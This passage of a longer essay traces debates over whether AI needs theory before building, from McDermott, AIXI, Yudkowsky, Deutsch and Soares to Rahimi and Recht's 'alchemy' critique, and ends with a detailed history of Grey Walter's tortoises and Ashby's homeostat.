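Logicians had tried to accommodate such reasoning with systems that draw a conclusion by default and withdraw it if new facts turn up. McDermott and Steve Hanks tested these systems on a short story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. The systems could not conclude that the man dies, because they equally allowed that the gun had somehow become unloaded during the wait. This difficulty is a form of the frame problem, the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged. McDermott decided that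 nobody could work out what a mind knows separately from the procedures that use the knowledge, so researchers would have to write programs.

Hutter also blames logic, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that the field had picked the wrong theory and needed a better one. In his account, which he admits is a caricature, AI researchers chose deduction as their foundation, failed to make it work and retreated to practical but limited algorithms. Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 workshop where the field began, was arguing for probability and induction but could not compete with the more dominant figures.

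McDermott's experience is still a problem for anyone who wants the theory finished first. Capable people worked for years on a formalism whose basic premise was wrong, and trying to derive particular conclusions from it did much to expose the mistake.

### Insight before engineering

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the general case in a 2008 essay, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He lists plans for building AI that all let people believe they can succeed without knowing how intelligence works. One is to buy a computer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural network on it. Others are to enter a vast number of common-sense facts, to wait for the internet to become complex enough, to copy a brain neuron by neuron, and to rerun evolution.

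Yudkowsky compares people with such plans to alchemists. An alchemist could not explain why a recipe should yield gold, and so had no right to expect it to. Similarly, he argues that critics of logic-based AI complained that it was too rigid or not parallel enough, but never asked its builders to show step by step how logical deductions would produce intelligence. The critics could not have shown this for neural networks either. Chemists eventually understood what the alchemists had been handling, and after that the work became much easier.

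Yudkowsky concedes in the essay that copying the brain or rerunning evolution would work eventually, even if rerunning evolution needed a computer the size of the Moon. Evolution produced people without a theory, so by his own account the strong claim that building must fail without one is false. He defends the weaker claim that people who lack insight have no good grounds for expecting success and will find everything harder. The economist Robin Hanson replied that some systems are just a mass of details, and that the record of powerful insights in AI was not encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a different question from how soon anyone will find them.

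The physicist David Deutsch made a stronger claim in his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*. He has no doubt that AGI is possible, because a universal computer can simulate any physical object, including a brain. But he thinks nobody knows what distinguishes the brain's program from all others. He proposes that it is the ability to create new explanations, and he says no one can program that ability until philosophers explain how it works. He compares expecting AGI without such an explanation to expecting skyscrapers to fly if people build them tall enough.

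Deutsch would not accept AIXI as the missing theory. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that knowledge begins with guesses that people then criticise, and that nobody gets it by extrapolating from experience. He points out that every year of his life through 1999 had begun with "19", yet he did not expect the next one to. This is a good argument against counting past cases, but AIXI instead favours short programs that fit the evidence. A program that adds one to the year every January is very short, fits the same evidence and predicts 2000.

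The philosophical breakthrough has not happened, but AI systems have begun to do original intellectual work without it. The results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups. Deutsch could reply that people chose those problems, and that proving a statement differs from explaining something nobody had thought to ask about. That distinction is fair, but it supports a narrower claim than the one he made in 2012.

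### People build things they do not understand

One objection to all these arguments is that engineers can build something that works before they have a theory of it. Soares accepted much of this in 2015, writing that trial and error had already produced many useful applications and that neural-network researchers could probably have got quite far without any formal probability theory. His main concern was the safety of machines that nobody understands.

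He did think theory brought better engineering, and he gave Cannell an example. The expert systems of the 1970s reasoned from databases of facts by ad hoc rules. Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent how facts bear on one another and how strongly. These replaced a whole class of such rules, even though the designers of expert systems could have said that the world was too messy for anything tidier. Cannell answered that graphical models had replaced the rules in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that elsewhere hand-written systems lasted until neural networks displaced them. Cannell overstated this for speech recognition, where statistical models had taken over well before neural networks did, but he was largely right that neural networks would replace the older programs in computer vision and the board game Go.

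Soares then imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AGI builds its many-layered model of the world. He expected the programmer to walk him through the method, and wondered whether Cannell expected to hear "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". In 2026 the second answer would be much nearer the truth. Engineers can describe the training in detail, but they can explain only parts of what the finished network does.

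However, trained systems do not clearly fail the Jupiter test. Soares counted answering questions in ordinary language among the problems people could already solve by brute force, given a box that scores the answers, and he called deep learning a powerful tool for making such problems practical to solve. By his account, a well-defined score was enough to get started, and predicting the next word of a text provides one. The theory existed, but the people who built the networks mostly did not work from it.

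By 2023 Soares was writing that the fastest way to build more powerful AI would probably continue to reveal little about how it works. He now wanted a science of artificial minds because he thought that without one, people had little hope of controlling machines smarter than themselves. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that attempts to understand intelligence hit dead ends for years, and that recent progress came from finding ways to "grow" AIs.

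The two still hold that people can understand intelligence. They argue that much the same genes let human brains both chip handaxes and design nuclear reactors, which suggests that brains rely on some general principle rather than a separate trick for each task. They add that programmers understand Deep Blue completely, so a machine can be very good at something and still be understood. They concede that a system like ChatGPT may stay hard to understand for decades. But their argument no longer depends on theory being necessary to build intelligence, and they say the book's central warning would stand even if nobody could ever understand intelligence.

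*From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter and Legg co-wrote with Genewein and others, connects AIXI to the systems that succeeded without it. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a large network to predict huge amounts of text can count as a rough approximation of Solomonoff's method with limited resources. Adding search and planning would bring the result closer to AIXI. They see this as some reason to think present methods can go a long way, though they call the argument neither complete nor conclusive. They also write that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that engineers may build a superintelligence before anyone has unified its theoretical foundations.

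## The case for experiment and partial theories, and where the three views part

Researchers who hold the third view accept that theory has not driven modern AI but object to how its builders work. They study working machines as well as use them, running experiments to look for regularities. Like Brooks, they expect to have many partial theories long before a complete one.

### Programs as experiments

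Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University had been writing AI programs together for twenty years when they won the 1975 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. In their award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they argued that every new program is an experiment. Programmers can inspect what they have designed, so a few runs and a look inside a theorem prover will reveal that it fails because there are too many possible proofs to search. Nobody needs to build a hundred copies and gather statistics to learn this.

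They expected the results to resemble the germ theory of disease rather than physics. Doctors can use that theory to decide what kind of cause to look for, even though many diseases have other causes. They thought AI programs had already supported two general hypotheses of this kind.

One of Newell and Simon's hypotheses was about physical symbol systems. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores patterns, called symbols, combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, change and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for an object, which lets the machine act on the object or respond to it. It can also stand for a process that the machine can carry out. An ordinary computer with a suitable program is a physical symbol system. Newell and Simon proposed that anything with general intelligence will turn out to be a physical symbol system, and that people can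 organise any large enough system of this kind to have general intelligence. They stressed that this was not a theorem and could be false.

They cited programs that played games, solved puzzles and scheduled work as evidence that symbols are enough for intelligence. For evidence that symbols are also necessary, they turned to psychology. Recordings of people thinking aloud as they worked on problems had given them many of the ideas for their General Problem Solver, a program of about 1957 that kept its methods separate from the details of each task. No rival theory of intelligence was as specific as a program, and they counted this as further evidence that symbols are necessary.

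This evidence was thin for so large a claim. Success at many separate tasks does not show that one system could do them all, and rivals later emerged. The trained networks of 2026 run on computers, but nobody wrote symbols into their weights, and it is still debatable whether anything in them counts as a symbol. If nothing does, symbols look much less necessary than Newell and Simon thought.

Their other hypothesis was that these systems solve problems by heuristic search, generating possible solutions and using clues to decide what to try next. Take the equation 5*X* + 2 = 3*X* + 10. A crude program could try one number after another, but a better one compares the equation with the target form, *X* = something, and removes the differences. It subtracts 3*X* from both sides, then subtracts 2, then divides by 2, and reaches *X* = 4 without a wrong step. Most problems have no such direct route,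 and the possibilities multiply as they do in chess, so the program needs good clues about which ones to ignore.

Newell and Simon made a good case that these methods came from experiment. Programs of the 1950s already worked by removing differences, or by searching next from the most promising position. Several people reinvented both ideas, but general discussions of them were hard to find until the middle or late 1960s. Even in 1976 there were only a few theorems about them. Researchers on theorem proving, who had drawn more on logic, resisted shortcuts they could not prove complete. They began to reconsider only after the number of possible proofs had repeatedly overwhelmed their programs. Newell and Simon did credit theory with one large step, Turing's universal machine, which he described before anyone had built a modern computer.

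Newell and Simon also reported, as an important finding, that brute-force search was an unpromising way to play good chess. No theory ruled it out, but programs that examined as many as a million branches played like competent amateurs, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred and seemed to rely on some 50,000 remembered patterns. Twenty-one years later, Deep Blue beat Kasparov with massive search. The experiments had shown what search could do on the computers of the time, but Newell and Simon had extended the conclusion to even the biggest and fastest computers. It would have been safer to vary how far ahead a program searched, keep the rest of it fixed, and measure how much stronger each extra move of lookahead made it.

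### Rigour as better experiments

Rahimi called for experiments of that sort in his 2017 speech, which he gave on behalf of himself and Benjamin Recht, his co-author on the paper that had won the award. LeCun took "alchemy" as an insult and replied with a defence of inventing first. About a week after the talk, in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that by "alchemy" they had meant a method that produces practical results, and by "rigor" chiefly better experiments, not more mathematics. They objected that being empirical had come to mean beating benchmarks, or trying things until something worked. They wanted simple theorems and the kind of controlled experiments that physicists run, not less invention.

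In an ablation study, researchers remove the changes they made to a system one at a time to see which ones improved it. Suppose a team makes three changes to a network and its score rises by two points. If the score falls only when the third change is removed, the other two probably did nothing. Hutson (2018) reported in *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* that Rahimi recommended such studies. The team should also check that the gain did not come from the extra time it spent adjusting the new network. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, likewise asked researchers to rule out alternative explanations and to separate their intuitions from what their evidence supports.

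Rahimi and Recht's main example was the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a network's weights, such as gradient descent or its variant Adam. Designing a network and finding a faster optimiser to train it could in principle be separate jobs, but in practice engineers keep changing the network until one of the usual optimisers can fit it. A new optimiser may then reduce the error on the training examples faster but produce a network that does worse on new examples. Rahimi and Recht concluded that the usual optimisers work because people have kept the networks that suit them, not because these optimisers have any special power to make networks learn.

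Programmers call this a leaky abstraction. An abstraction lets someone use a component without knowing how it works inside, and it leaks when those inner workings affect the rest of the system anyway. The leak limits what a partial theory can do. Someone could prove that an optimiser reaches the lowest training error sooner, but an engineer could not decide from the theorem alone whether to use it.

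Optimisers have remained hard to improve. The *2026 ICML Tutorial* on the subject, from a leading machine learning conference, cites a 2025 comparison in which new optimisers gave smaller gains than their inventors had claimed, and the gains shrank as the models grew. The team behind a 2025 guide tried newer methods and went back to AdamW, a version of Adam. These results fit Rahimi and Recht's explanation, but they would also occur if the old optimisers were just hard to beat. The tutorial quotes Recht as saying, "I'm skeptical that optimization theory helps us do anything".

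The talk also gave three examples of how easily training can go wrong, and Rahimi and Recht had to correct one of them. Training had failed after a change in how the software rounded numbers, which made gradient descent look alarmingly fragile. A colleague found the cause. Adam divides each step by a figure based on a running average of the squares of recent slopes. The average normally keeps 0.999 of its old value and adds 0.001 of the new measurement. The new rounding turned 0.999 into 1, so the average, which starts at zero, stayed there, and Adam divided by zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was a software bug and not a weakness of the algorithm. They stood by the other two examples, in which merely adding up the same numbers in a different order could lead gradient descent to a very different solution. (Computers round as they add, so the order slightly changes the total.)

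Another colleague doubted an example in which gradient descent failed to converge when training a small two-layer network. The problem's condition number, which measures how lopsided it is, was extremely high at 10²⁰. Rahimi and Recht reduced it to 10⁵, ran the example again and saw similar behaviour. In both cases a specific doubt led to a specific check. One of their claims survived and the other did not, and these checks support their method better than the speech did.

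Rahimi agreed with LeCun more than their quarrel suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he accepted that alchemical methods are important and said that "math for math's sake won't help". He thought the problem was teaching. Experts like LeCun had built their intuitions through many experiments, but newcomers heard only about entire models and could not tell what each part did. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a blog post about the exchange, grants LeCun's point when the goal is practical, but argues that when the goal is to understand the terrain, it makes sense to start where the light is and work outwards. Supporters of the 2026 proposal for a learning mechanics also put experiment ahead of formal proof, as *thoughts on learning mechanics* notes.

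### Scores and fragments

Advocates of theory can object that most experiments in AI explain nothing. The usual experiment is a benchmark, in which researchers train models on one set of data and rank them on another. Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, complained that such contests show which algorithm is faster but not why. Rahimi and Recht agree, so the objection applies to common practice, not to the experiments they want. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* credits benchmarks with driving the field's past progress but says they are now in crisis. Researchers reuse the same test data so heavily that, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, it is unclear why the rankings should be reliable.

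Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind thinks the problem goes beyond benchmarks. Nguyen writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that results in deep learning usually come from exploration and rarely from confirming a prediction. Researchers have found regularities, but most hold only in settings similar to the original ones, whereas the theory of gravity covers both a falling stone and the Moon.

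David Marr had made a harsher version of the complaint about the programs of the 1970s. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wanted researchers to work out what a program should compute, and why, before choosing an algorithm. Mathematicians have done this for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, so engineers can compute it in several ways without having to work out again what it is. Marr thought most AI programs were just large collections of processes, in which hundreds of small decisions could hide the one that mattered. If such a program also performed badly, researchers were left with almost nothing. He accepted that Shannon's exhaustive search could solve chess in principle, but thought the pieces of computation that players actually use were the interesting part.

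Marr conceded that some problems may have no simple theory. So many forces act on a folding protein, each decisive at some moment, that a simplified account may always leave out something essential. He suspected that English grammar might be similar. Trained networks now predict the shapes of proteins and write grammatical English, and nobody has found a simple theory of either, which fits his suspicion without proving it. Marr also saw that failing to find a theory never shows that none exists. Researchers who don't know whether general intelligence has a simple theory therefore can't tell whether to keep looking for one.

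Builders have a different objection, that partial theories never add up to an account of the whole. Newell (1972) made this objection to experimental psychology in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*. He admired the papers he was reviewing but could not see how they would ever fit together. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and 24 either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel. The questions only became less clear over time. For example, people who hear three items in each ear at once find it easier to report everything from one ear and then the other than to report the items in pairs. Psychologists had written hundreds of papers about this over eighteen years and were still proposing new explanations.

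Newell thought the problem was that people can do the same task by different methods. Averages can hide this. If ten people each learn something in a single jump, one on each successive trial, the average rises smoothly by ten percentage points a trial, although nobody learned gradually. To identify which method a person is using, a researcher needs both a theory of memory and an account of how the mind selects and orders its steps. Without that account, somebody can always suggest another method.

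He proposed building models that carry out a whole task, studying one complex task from every side, or writing one program to do many tasks. Donald Dansereau had come close to the second in a thesis on mental multiplication, with problems like 17 × 638. His program needed figures such as the time it takes to move a number in and out of memory. He measured these in separate small experiments instead of adjusting them until the program's total times matched people's. Results from small experiments can therefore add up if a model of the whole task requires them. *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), a blog post named after the paper, traces Soar to the idea of one program for many tasks. Soar was the general system Newell worked on until his death in 1992.

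Newell thought AI, unlike psychology, was already accumulating results, because people kept writing programs that did everything the earlier ones did and more. That is progress in what machines can do, but explanations of how they do it can accumulate more slowly, as they have in deep learning.

### Four disputed points

The three views differ on four questions that evidence can help to answer. The first is whether people can build a working agent without a formal account of it. LeCun and Brooks would expect them to, with the theory coming later. Newell and Simon would expect the same and add that studying the agent will show which parts made it work. Advocates of theory disagree with each other. Soares accepted that people can build an agent this way, and Yudkowsky accepted that they might eventually, but Deutsch ruled it out for a general intelligence. Only a generally intelligent agent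 built without a formal theory would therefore be evidence against Deutsch's claim, so a simple working robot doesn't count against it.

People within each camp disagree about whether hand-building can reach general intelligence. Sutton expects it to stall, whereas Brooks left the question open for his robots. Among those who put theory first, McCarthy was hopeful and Yudkowsky was not. In 1976, Newell and Simon saw no limit to symbol systems, although they admitted that each major new undertaking took a great deal of building. The useful evidence is the record of whether hand-written systems kept getting broader as their makers added to them.

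The three views differ on how theory affects what people build. In LeCun's account of history, the invention usually comes first, so theory seldom guides it. Soares would expect designers to begin from a solution in principle, as chess programmers did. Researchers who favour experiment would expect theory to improve particular components, such as a search method or a training rule, without settling the design of the whole. Testing these views requires evidence that designers used a theory, not just that the theory came first, since it may exist for decades before a machine appears and play no part in its design.

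Finally, the three views differ on whether people can rely on a system without a theory of it. Those who build first have said the least about this, but their approach implies that testing and repair will be enough, at least in conditions like those in which the system has already been used. Soares and Yudkowsky predict that this will fail for machines smarter than their makers, because a mistake may be impossible to repair. Someone who shares Rahimi and Recht's view would trust a system only in conditions where controlled experiments have shown how it behaves, and would expect surprises elsewhere. A long record of safe use would support the builders' view only if it included conditions that nobody had tested beforehand.

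## The first autonomous machines: Grey Walter's tortoises and Ashby's homeostat

In the late 1940s two British researchers built machines that changed their behaviour in response to their surroundings. Grey Walter, a physiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, built robot "tortoises" based on an informal idea about nerve cells. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and director of research at Barnwood House in Gloucester, built the homeostat to demonstrate a mathematical theory. The two men belonged to the same scientific dining club. Their machines had different purposes, but they allow an early comparison of building with and without a formal theory.

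### Walter's two-cell brain

Walter estimated that the human brain had ten billion cells, far too many to copy in hardware. He wondered whether the brain's abilities came less from the number of cells than from the richness of their connections. Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, points out that Walter treated this as a testable hypothesis. If it was right, even two or three connected elements should produce a surprising range of behaviour.

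To see how large the range might be, Walter imagined a creature with only two brain cells, A and B. Activity in A produces one type of behaviour, *a*, and activity in B another, *b*. He counted seven modes for this creature.

| Cells | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Neither is active | none |
| Only A is active | *a* |
| Only B is active | *b* |
| Both are active, independently | *a* and *b* mixed |
| A drives B | *b*, subordinate to A |
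| B drives A | *a*, subordinate to B |
| Each drives the other | *a* and *b* in alternation |

Walter noted that an observer could recognise the first four by watching the creature, but would have to interfere with its brain to identify the other three. He estimated that 1,000 cells could be connected in about 10³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ways, which is roughly the number if each of the 999,000 possible one-way links is either present or absent. He thought that even if many millions of these patterns were useless or fatal, enough would remain for any creature.

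Nobody could derive from this arithmetic which pattern of connections would get a robot round a chair, so it is not a theory of behaviour. Walter had to build robots to find that pattern.

### How the tortoise worked

Walter built the first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, in a back room of his house with the help of his wife and colleague, Vivian. The Grey Walter Online Archive dates the work to between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949.

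Each tortoise was a tricycle with a shell. One motor drove the front wheel, and a second steered it by turning its vertical shaft, always in the same direction. A photocell on top of the shaft turned with the wheel, so it always faced the way the wheel was driving. A shroud around the photocell admitted light only from the front.

Two valves (vacuum tubes that amplify a signal) each controlled a relay, an electrically operated switch. Each relay sent current to the driving motor when it was on and to the steering motor when it was off. Relay 1 could deliver only about half as much current as relay 2 because its supply ran through a headlamp and a resistor. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015) describes each relay in the circuit that Walter's technician built in 1951.

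| Situation | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving motor | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | on | off | half speed | full speed |
| Moderate light | on | on | full speed | off |
| Bright light | off | on | full speed | half speed |

In the dark, the first valve conducts strongly and keeps relay 1 on, while its low output voltage holds the second valve off. The front wheel drives slowly and keeps turning, so the tortoise crosses the floor in a series of loops.

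When the photocell picks up a moderate light, the current through the first valve drops slightly, too little to release relay 1, but the second valve amplifies the drop and switches relay 2 on. The steering stops and the tortoise speeds up. Its wheel is seldom pointing straight ahead at that moment, so the tortoise gradually curves away until the photocell loses the light. The steering then restarts and swings the wheel through nearly a full turn before the photocell picks up the light again. Each clumsy correction leaves the tortoise facing the light more directly.

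Light gets four times stronger when the distance halves. Close to a lamp, the change in the first valve is large enough to release relay 1 without further amplification. The steering motor then starts again at half speed while the wheel still drives at full speed, and the tortoise veers away.

The tortoise's shell hangs from a rubber mount. When the shell bumps into something, or tips on a steep slope, it closes a contact that connects the output of the second valve to the input of the first. Each valve now feeds the other, so the circuit oscillates instead of amplifying light signals. About once a second the relays swap between their settings for darkness and for bright light, which makes the tortoise push, turn and push again until its shell swings free. The tortoise cannot respond to light during this time, so escaping from an obstacle takes priority over approaching a lamp. Rodney Brooks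 later built this kind of ranking into his robots in layers.

If a relay that is on counts as an active cell, these patterns match four of Walter's seven modes: A alone, B alone, both together, and A and B alternating.

Some of the tortoises' behaviour had no dedicated circuit. If lightweight objects stood between a tortoise and a lamp, it pushed them aside as it went back and forth, and sometimes left them in a neat row against the wall. When Walter placed a tortoise midway between two equal lamps, it did not get stuck, because its turning photocell picked up one lamp before the other. It went to that lamp, veered off when the light became too strong, and headed for the other. This supported Walter's hypothesis, since two valves produced more varied behaviour than most people would have guessed from the parts.

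### What Holland found in the archives

This step-by-step explanation comes from an unfinished typescript of about 1960, which Holland found in the Burden Institute's archives and published in full in 2003. Walter evidently understood his machine well, but in *Scientific American* in 1950 and in his 1953 book *The Living Brain* he said so little about the mechanism that Holland thinks it would be practically impossible to work out from these accounts how the tortoise produced each behaviour.

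Holland also checked whether the tortoises had done what Walter reported. The only known film of Elmer and Elsie is a BBC newsreel from about 1950. In it, one tortoise fails to escape from obstacles, and part of the footage runs at double speed. At the end Elsie heads straight for its hutch, almost certainly because someone had disabled the steering.

A set of long-exposure photographs is better evidence. Walter fixed a candle to each tortoise's back so that the flame traced its path. The traces clearly show the tortoises exploring in loops and making long runs towards a light. They show avoidance of bright light less clearly, because a tortoise that merely stopped detecting a lamp would leave much the same trace as one that veered away from it.

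Walter's boldest claim was that a biologist who saw an animal behave as his tortoise did in front of a mirror would be justified in crediting the animal with self-recognition. The tortoise's headlamp was lit only while the steering motor was running. When the photocell picked up the lamp's reflection, the steering stopped and the lamp went out. With no reflection left, the steering restarted and the lamp came on again. According to Walter, the tortoise flickered and jigged in a way it did nowhere else.

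The surviving photograph of Elsie at a mirror does not show this dance. It shows a regular movement towards the glass and back, not the irregular, complicated path in Walter's published drawing. The candle was also much brighter than the headlamp, and it stayed lit whatever the tortoise did. Holland thinks Elsie was probably approaching the candle's reflection, hitting the mirror and backing off, though he allows that there may have been a real dance on other occasions.

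The tortoises were also supposed to recharge themselves. Walter reasoned that a run-down battery would weaken the amplification, so the bright lamp in the hutch would no longer drive the tortoise away, and it would go in and connect to a charger. Holland found no record that this ever worked completely. The lamp set the original hutch on fire, and the replacement had no charger. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* reports that neither a restored tortoise nor the replicas have recharged themselves. It also quotes a 1951 article that explains the mechanism differently, saying that a weak battery could not turn the steering motor. Without a recorded case of a tortoise recharging itself, we can't tell which explanation is right.

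Elmer and Elsie disappeared after 1951, but two of the six tortoises that the technician, W. J. "Bunny" Warren, built that year survive. In 1995 a team at the University of the West of England built two replicas of one of these with Warren's help, and named them Ninja and Amy. The Grey Walter Online Archive expresses confidence that they accurately reproduce the original behaviour. However, the replicas have modern motors, because the old ones needed frequent skilled maintenance, and Warren's tortoises were much better made than Elmer and Elsie. The replicas therefore show that the circuit works, but not how often the first two tortoises behaved as Walter said.

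Even with these doubts, Walter had built a working agent without a formal theory of its behaviour. He relied on well-understood electronics and knew how an amplifier turns into an oscillator, but he had no account that would have let someone else predict what the tortoise would do in a new room. Because he published so little of what he knew, other people had trouble checking his claims or improving on the design.

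### Ashby's theory of adaptation

Ashby worked in the opposite order. From 1928 until his death in 1972, he recorded his thoughts about the brain in notebooks that ran to 7,189 pages. Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, traces the homeostat to an entry of 19 November 1946, in which Ashby looked for further principles for a machine "to illustrate stability".

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) resolved "to accept nothing that could not be stated in mathematical form", because he feared he might otherwise change the meaning of a word without noticing. He wanted to know how a machine that follows fixed rules can improve its behaviour. His standard example was a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may spit at the fire or walk almost into it, but later it settles at a comfortable distance. Ashby defined adaptation as keeping certain essential variables, such as body temperature,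 within the limits the animal can survive. On this definition, an adapted animal and its environment together form a stable system.

Ashby then proved that any isolated system that switches between regular ways of behaving must contain at least one quantity that stays constant and then jumps, which he called a step-function. Suppose a drug slows a frog's heart in every test on one day and speeds it up in every test on the next. Something must have changed overnight, and it must have held steady during each day, or the results would have been irregular.

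In an ultrastable system, a step-function jumps to a new value whenever a variable reaches its limit, which changes how the whole system behaves. If the new behaviour also drives a variable to its limit, another jump follows. The jumps stop only when the system happens on a setting that keeps every variable within its limits. Ashby compared this to natural selection, because unstable settings cause their own replacement and stable ones last.

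Two variables are enough to show how it works. Let *x* and *y* be the distances of two pointers from their central positions. Suppose *x* changes at the rate −*x* + *py*, and *y* at the rate −*y* + *qx*. The minus signs mean that each pointer tends to return to the centre, while *p* and *q* measure how strongly each one pushes the other. If the product *pq* is below 1, both pointers come to rest at the centre, and if it is above 1, they move farther and farther away from it.

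Say *p* is 2 and *q* is −2. The product is −4, so the system is stable. If someone reverses the first connection, *p* becomes −2, the product becomes 4, and the pointers move apart until one reaches its limit. The system then replaces *q* with a random number. If the new *q* is −3, the product is 6 and the pointers stay at their limits, which triggers another change. If the next *q* is 1, the product is −2 and the pointers return to the centre. The system has compensated for the reversal, although no part of it detected what had changed.

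### The homeostat

The homeostat had four such pointers, and Ashby described it with equations of the same general form. He built it from military surplus parts. Each of its four units had a pivoted magnet with a wire that dipped into a trough of water. A voltage ran across the trough, so the wire picked up a signal that depended on the magnet's position. A valve turned this signal into a current proportional to the magnet's distance from the centre. The current went to coils on the other three units and pushed their magnets to one side or the other.

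The current could pass through a switch with 25 positions on its way to a coil. Each position gave the push a different direction and strength, and Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the unit's switch advanced one position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back. The homeostat's four switches had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations of settings.

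In one experiment, Ashby connected two units and manually reversed the first unit's effect on the second. The magnets ran to their limits, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to reverse the second unit's effect on the first, which made the pair stable again. When he repeated the experiment, the switch took three steps to restore stability.

A more interesting test used a complication Ashby had not thought of when designing the machine. With three units running, he tied two of the magnets together with a light glass fibre. The system became unstable, then reached new settings that kept it steady. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, so the new settings had depended on the fibre. This agrees with the theory that an ultrastable system settles on whatever is stable in its actual conditions, including conditions its designer never considered.

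Ashby thought ultrastability could save designers a lot of work. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to an aeroplane's ailerons the wrong way round, it will increase every roll until the aeroplane turns over. An ultrastable autopilot would try other settings once the roll became too large. Ashby estimated that an ordinary system of a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments to be stable, while the designer of an ultrastable system has to specify only about six things.

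Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named the new science of cybernetics, called the idea "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day", according to Haug. Ashby described the homeostat as an objective and independent test of his reasoning. It was only partly independent, because he had built it to satisfy his own definition of an ultrastable system. Its success showed that his reasoning held for real magnets and valves, but not that a brain works the same way.

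When Ashby presented the homeostat at a cybernetics conference in New York in 1952, the engineer Julian Bigelow asked how reaching an equilibrium by chance could count as learning. If you keep banging a box that has a ball bearing inside and a hole in the bottom, he said, the ball will eventually fall out, and on Ashby's view the box has learned something. Ashby replied that an animal that has learned behaves differently afterwards, and so did the homeostat. That is hard to fault as a definition of learning, but it means Bigelow's box learns in the same sense as an animal does.

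### Why a bigger homeostat would fail

Ashby was at least as critical of the homeostat as Bigelow was. He pointed out that its success was all or nothing, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day. If the machine adapted to one environment and then to another, it usually lost the first adaptation, as if a child who learned three times two forgot two times two.

The homeostat's most serious problem was the time it needed to find a stable setting. Suppose each setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and the homeostat takes a second on average to find one that is. Only one setting in a thousand would be stable in three environments, and finding it would take about 100 seconds. For twenty environments, the search would take about 3.2 billion centuries.

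Ashby made a similar calculation for the number of variables. He imagined a system of a thousand variables, each with a one in two chance of becoming stable in any second, and compared three ways they could all settle. Each variable is like a coin tossed once a second, with heads meaning stable. In the first case, all the coins must come up heads on the same toss. In the second, you toss one coin until it comes up heads, then move on to the next. In the third, you toss them all, then keep tossing only those that haven't come up heads.

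| How the variables settle | Average wait |
|---|---|
| All at once | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes |
| Independently | about 11 seconds |

Ashby printed lower figures for the last two, about eight minutes and half a second. He seems to have multiplied by a half where his formulas divide by it, and he intended the last figure only as a rough estimate. The slips hardly matter with a gap of nearly 300 powers of ten. His physical example was the growth of a crystal. A visible crystal contains billions of molecules and would never form if they all had to line up at once, but it grows easily because they can join one at a time.

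In the homeostat every magnet affected every other, so a larger version would have been in the first row of the table. Ashby concluded, without building one, that a homeostat with a hundred units had for practical purposes no chance of adapting.

Part of Ashby's argument depended on experiment. He wanted to know how likely a large system with random connections was to be stable, but as far as he knew, nobody had solved the mathematics. He therefore filled grids with random whole numbers from −9 to 9 to represent the connections of different systems, and tested each system for stability. The work grew so quickly with the size of the grid that he could test only small ones. The results suggested that large random systems are rarely stable, though he admitted that they proved little.

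Walter reached a similar limit by building machines. He added a circuit called CORA to a tortoise, which linked a whistle to a light after the two had occurred together ten to twenty times, so that the tortoise would then approach the whistle alone. IEEE Spectrum reports that he thought he could add more circuits and senses, but that they would make the tortoise less stable and its behaviour would eventually become too hard to model. He built no more robots after CORA. His judgement was sound, but he could not tell from it how many circuits would be too many or what to change. Ashby could estimate how fast the search time grew, and he could trace the problem through his calculation to the assumption that everything had to settle together.

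The calculation applies only to machines that search by trial and error, which Ashby defined as a process where each new trial is merely different from the last and no more likely to succeed. Gradient descent doesn't meet that condition because it uses the slope of the error to choose each step, and engineers use it to train networks with billions of weights. Someone who read Ashby's figures in 1952 as a limit on all adaptive machines would have been badly wrong.

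Ashby's own solution was to let parts of a system settle separately. The parts could not be completely separate, because parts that never affect each other cannot coordinate a complicated animal. He proposed variables that stay constant much of the time, so that groups of them can work independently for a while and then reconnect. For example, a learner driver swerves when changing gear, but a skilled driver can change gear without affecting the steering.

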